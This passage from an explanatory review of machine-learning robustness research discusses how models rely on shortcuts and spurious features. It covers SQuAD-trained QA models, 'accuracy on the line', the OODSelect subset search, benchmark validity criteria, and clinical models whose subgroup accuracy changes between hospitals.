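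One of their methods, confidence regularisation, trains a model to be less confident about questions that a deliberately biased model can answer using a shortcut. They applied it to a BERT model to reduce its reliance on the distance between the answer and the question's words. The model's F1 score rose by 7.5 points on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google. But its accuracy gap for word distance also grew, by 1.1 points, so reduced reliance on that shortcut can't explain the gain.

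The methods' averages show the same mismatch. LearnedMixin reduced the gaps most, but lowered F1 on the other datasets by 5.3 points. Confidence regularisation raised F1 on those datasets by 2.3 points, and repeating the rarer kind of question in training lowered it by 0.5. LearnedMixin often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too, so its poor results on the other datasets may partly reflect a generally weaker model.

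The gaps predicted performance on new data better when Mikula and colleagues compared pretrained models instead of repair methods. Models with smaller gaps generally did better on the other datasets, except for T5, which had the best scores on those datasets but not the smallest gaps. A larger or better pretrained model may improve on everything at once, so small gaps and good results on new data could occur together even if neither caused the other.

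### Datasets that share shortcuts

Štefánik and colleagues tested the relationship more directly. They ranked models trained only on SQuAD by how little each relied on five shortcuts, then ranked the same models by accuracy on SQuAD's validation set and on five other datasets. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It ranges from −1 to 1.

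| Dataset | Agreement with the ranking by low reliance (τ) | Reliance of a model trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 15.3% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 2.8% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 3.1% |
| SQuAD validation set | 0.70 | 3.2% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 16.2% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 3.2% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for TriviaQA and AdversarialQA are 0.87 and 0.78, which leaves the order the same.)

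A τ of 0.09 means that the two rankings agree on only about 55% of the pairs, compared with 50% by chance. At 0.70, they agree on about 85%. The original validation set would therefore have been better than NaturalQuestions or SearchQA for finding the model least reliant on shortcuts.

There were only ten models, so chance alone would give τ a standard deviation of about 0.25. The results for NaturalQuestions and SearchQA are compatible with no relationship, and the differences among the top four datasets may be due to chance. The validation set also has an advantage, because Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on the same SQuAD questions. A model that happens to do well on the questions where a shortcut fails gets both higher accuracy and lower measured reliance.

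Some of the agreement may also reflect general ability, since better models tend to do better on every dataset. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) controls for this when comparing two new datasets by predicting a model's accuracy on each from its accuracy on the original data, then checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. The same method could test whether a gap predicts accuracy on new data any better than accuracy on the original data does.

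Štefánik and colleagues suggest that some datasets are poor tests because they share SQuAD's shortcuts. To check, they trained a RoBERTa-Large model on each dataset and measured its reliance on those shortcuts by the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions where the shortcut fails. The models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on the shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD (last column of the table). Mikula and colleagues had likewise found that every shortcut a model learned from SQuAD also appeared in a model trained on at least one other dataset.

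A model that relies more on a shortcut can still score higher on new data if the shortcut works often enough there. Suppose model A answers 95% of questions correctly when a shortcut works and 60% when it fails, while model B answers 90% and 75%. B has the smaller gap, 15 points compared with 35. If the shortcut works for 90% of the questions in a new dataset, A scores 91.5% and B scores 88.5%. If it works for only half, A scores 77.5% and B scores 82.5%. B scores higher only when the shortcut works for fewer than 75% of the questions.

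Shared shortcuts are only part of the explanation, though. TriviaQA was the best test of reliance on the shortcuts, even though models trained on it learned them strongly. Models trained on NaturalQuestions learned them no more than models trained on SQuAD did, yet it was the worst test. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that format matters too. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those in NaturalQuestions contain references, so these datasets may mainly test how well a model copes with unfamiliar formatting. That would be a content effect, which reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts wouldn't predict.

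### Tests in which the shortcut still works

Across many datasets, models that are more accurate on the original data are also more accurate on new data. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line" because plotting the models' two accuracies against each other gives roughly a rising line. Researchers often take it as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare, because if models gained much of their original accuracy from shortcuts that fail elsewhere, the most accurate ones should sometimes do worse than others on new data.

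Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the pattern comes from the choice of test data. They derive conditions under which a distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by some of the same researchers, gives one such condition, which is that the spurious correlation has to reverse in the new data or become sufficiently weak compared with the noise. In the example of models A and B, the shortcut's success rate has to fall below 75% in the new dataset.

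Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading test datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line. They call such datasets misspecified, meaning that the datasets lack the harmful change they are supposed to test for. Misspecification would also help explain why ordinary training often matches or beats methods designed for robustness on these datasets. If a useful shortcut keeps working in the test data, a method that removes it gains no accuracy by doing so.

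Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the problem with a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many of the X-rays with a collapsed lung also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relied on tubes could miss the condition in untreated patients, who correspond to the Just Main subgroup and need the diagnosis most. X-rays from a second hospital would not expose the problem if most of its patients with collapsed lungs also had tubes, so one would have to test the model on untreated patients.

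A test set in which the shortcut still works is "misspecified" only as a test of reliance. It may still be a good guide to accuracy in places where the shortcut also works. The absence of accuracy on the line doesn't prove that a dataset is a good test of reliance, since other differences between the datasets could break the pattern.

The pattern also depends on which models researchers compare. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a more varied selection of models than earlier studies and found that, for several real-world datasets, models with higher accuracy on the original data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. Earlier studies had almost never seen this.

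### Searching for examples where better models do worse

Even when accuracy on a whole test set rises with original accuracy, it may fall on part of the set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find such parts without labels for any spurious feature. It works as follows:

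1. Train between 710 and 4,200 models on the original data, varying their design, pretraining and settings.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out original data, and record which examples in the new data it classifies correctly.
3. Fix the size of the subset to look for, and give every new example a weight between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation across models between original accuracy and accuracy on the weighted examples as low as possible. A penalty keeps the total weight close to the chosen size.
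5. Measure the correlation on the selected examples again, using models that played no part in the selection.

They repeated this for subsets of many sizes. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Task | New examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | detect any abnormal finding | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
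| CivilComments | detect toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | detect tumours in tissue slides | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | recognise objects | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4 | detect tumours in tissue slides | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | recognise wild animals | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | recognise objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

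The chest X-ray subset is the only one that makes up more than half of its test set. The correlation was 0.86 for all the X-rays and −0.60 for the subset. In Terra Incognita, a dataset of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, the correlation was 0.89 for the full test set and −0.77 for a subset of 1,000 pictures. The selected pictures included infrared shots and partly hidden bobcats, while those left out included bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

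A search designed to find a negative correlation could easily find one by chance in the models it used. Testing on separate models guards against this. The correlation remained negative when the search and test models came from different architecture families, though its strength changed. On random subsets, the correlation was positive, as it was on the full test set. It was near zero on the examples that models misclassified most often, so the selected subsets aren't simply the hardest or most poorly labelled examples.

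These checks are evidence that the negative relationship holds for other models trained on the same data. They don't test whether it holds for other images, because the test models classified the same examples that the search had selected. The size of a subset also doesn't show how common such cases would be at another hospital or with other cameras.

A negative correlation also doesn't mean that accuracy falls steeply. Accuracy on all the X-rays is a weighted average of accuracy on the selected 77% and on the other 23%. For the overall figure to rise while accuracy on the selected X-rays falls, accuracy on the others must rise more than three times as fast. If accuracy on the others rose by two points for each point of original accuracy, accuracy on the selected X-rays could fall by only about 0.6 points.

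*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) reports the claim that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. But a correlation of −0.60 means only that the better models tend to do worse on the subset, not that the best model comes last. The wording of the paper's abstract is also stronger in the preprint, where accuracy on the line "is often" a result of combining different kinds of example, than in the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues, where it "can be".

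Spurious features are a plausible cause of the negative correlations, but so are differences in labeling. Suppose two hospitals label borderline X-rays by different standards. The models that had best learned the original hospital's standard would match the new hospital's labels least often, even if they didn't rely on spurious features. The check on the most frequently misclassified examples wouldn't rule this out, because weaker models might get many of the borderline cases right.

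For the X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues used medical records to compare the subset with the full test set. The two differed in the patients' sex and race, how often support devices such as tubes appeared, and how common some conditions of the lung lining were. These differences suggest where to look for a spurious feature. One could then divide the X-rays by, for instance, whether a support device is present, and calculate the gaps as usual.

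### Benchmarks that disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that repair methods that do well on one benchmark for robustness to spurious features can do badly on another, which suggests that this robustness is not a single ability. In published results for worst-group accuracy, the best method on Waterbirds (bird pictures with pasted backgrounds) was the second worst on NICO++ (objects photographed in varied contexts). The methods' scores were about equally spread out on both benchmarks, so the disagreement didn't arise because one benchmark had become too easy to distinguish the methods.

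Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Ordinary training must fail on it, in the sense that accuracy differs substantially between subgroups.
- It must distinguish between repair methods by giving them different worst-group accuracies.
- It must agree with similar benchmarks about which methods are best, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

To apply the last criterion, they needed a measure of similarity. They train one model in the ordinary way and another that gives more weight to small subgroups, which penalises it for using the spurious feature. They then compare the probabilities that the two models give to the correct labels in the worst subgroup:

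K = log [P(correct labels | reweighted model) / P(correct labels | ordinary model)]

A high K means the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. Two benchmarks are similar if their K values are similar. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, where the reweighted model did worse than the ordinary one.

The disagreement between Waterbirds and NICO++ is therefore less surprising, since NICO++ was designed to be hard mainly for reasons other than spurious features. *NICO++* (2023) reports that, of the datasets it compares, NICO++ has the largest change in the kinds of image and the smallest change in the relationship between images and labels. A method that shrinks the gaps addresses a change in that relationship, so there is little reason to expect it to help much on NICO++.

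*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a similar explanation. Methods that use subgroup labels have an advantage when the spurious signal is simple and changes strongly between datasets, like the background in Waterbirds, but not when the changes are subtle and affect many aspects of an image at once. The paper also shows that the accuracy lost to a shortcut depends on the amount of training data. In a task where the colour of a digit is misleading, an ordinary model trained on 500 examples scored 69.0% on new data, against 82.0% for a model that saw only grey images. With 2,000 examples, the scores were 90.0% and 93.0%.

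Of the benchmarks Bell and colleagues examined, ImageNetBG failed all three criteria. MultiNLI, a text dataset, failed only the last. They attribute this failure to researchers using MultiNLI for a purpose its creators hadn't intended.

They recommend choosing the repair method that does best on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. In their test, this gave the best worst-group accuracy, or tied for the best, on five of eight datasets. But it beat the usual practice, choosing the method with the best average across all benchmarks, by only about 0.3 points on average. Choosing by the average across valid benchmarks did slightly better still, because the closest benchmark led to a poor choice for one dataset. The results therefore support excluding invalid benchmarks somewhat more than they support relying on the most similar one.

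### From one hospital to another

Hospitals provide a practical test of whether gaps carry over to new data, because developers often train a medical model at one hospital and use it at others. Most of the available studies provide only indirect evidence, because they divide patients by age, sex or race instead of by a suspected shortcut.

Some subgroup differences do carry over to new data. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested a model that uses chest scans to identify patients whose hearts pump weakly. Its results at a second hospital followed a similar pattern to the original test, with better results for men than women and the best results by age for people over 65. But the differences may not have been the same size, and estimating accuracy at a new hospital requires knowing their size.

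Average results often change little between hospitals, which can hide larger changes. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a review of six studies, includes a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza and normal scans. On outside data, its AUC barely changed, from 0.91 to 0.90, but its recall fell from 87.9% to 83.4% and the share of negative cases it classified correctly rose from 87.2% to 91.2%. A shift in the scores with an unchanged threshold could explain this. Such a shift can also change the recall gap and the hallucination gap, because both depend on the threshold.

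*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) divides the patients at each new hospital into those who resemble the patients used to develop the model and those who don't. The model did markedly worse on the unfamiliar patients in every case. The usual test at a new hospital gives only an average over both groups, which depends on how many unfamiliar patients the hospital has. Dividing the patients this way before calculating the gaps would help separate the content effect from the size effect.

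A model's average performance at a new hospital can improve while its results for a subgroup get worse. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) added data from other hospitals to the training sets of intensive care models. At one test hospital, the overall AUC rose with every addition, while the AUC for Black patients fell significantly each time. Across the experiments, the change in a subgroup's AUC had no statistically significant relationship with the number of patients added from that subgroup or with the change in its share of the training data.

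Hospitals may also not record the subgroups that matter most. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used algorithms to search medical images for groups on which a model does badly, and found significantly larger differences than between demographic groups. Some of that excess is expected because the algorithms were looking for large differences, but a hidden group with poor results could still be much more common at another hospital.

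Methods for finding hidden subgroups have the same difficulty with new data. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) compared two versions of such a method. The simpler version did slightly better on retinal photographs like those it was developed on, but the fuller version did better on photographs from a handheld camera, with an average F1 score of 60.8 against 52.6. A developer who compared them only on the first kind of photograph would have chosen the worse version for the handheld camera.

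The most direct remedy is to label a sample of images from the new hospital and measure each subgroup's accuracy again. If the subgroup accuracies match the original ones within their margins of error, the old gaps and the new subgroup sizes are enough to predict overall accuracy. Otherwise, the new measurements should replace the old ones.
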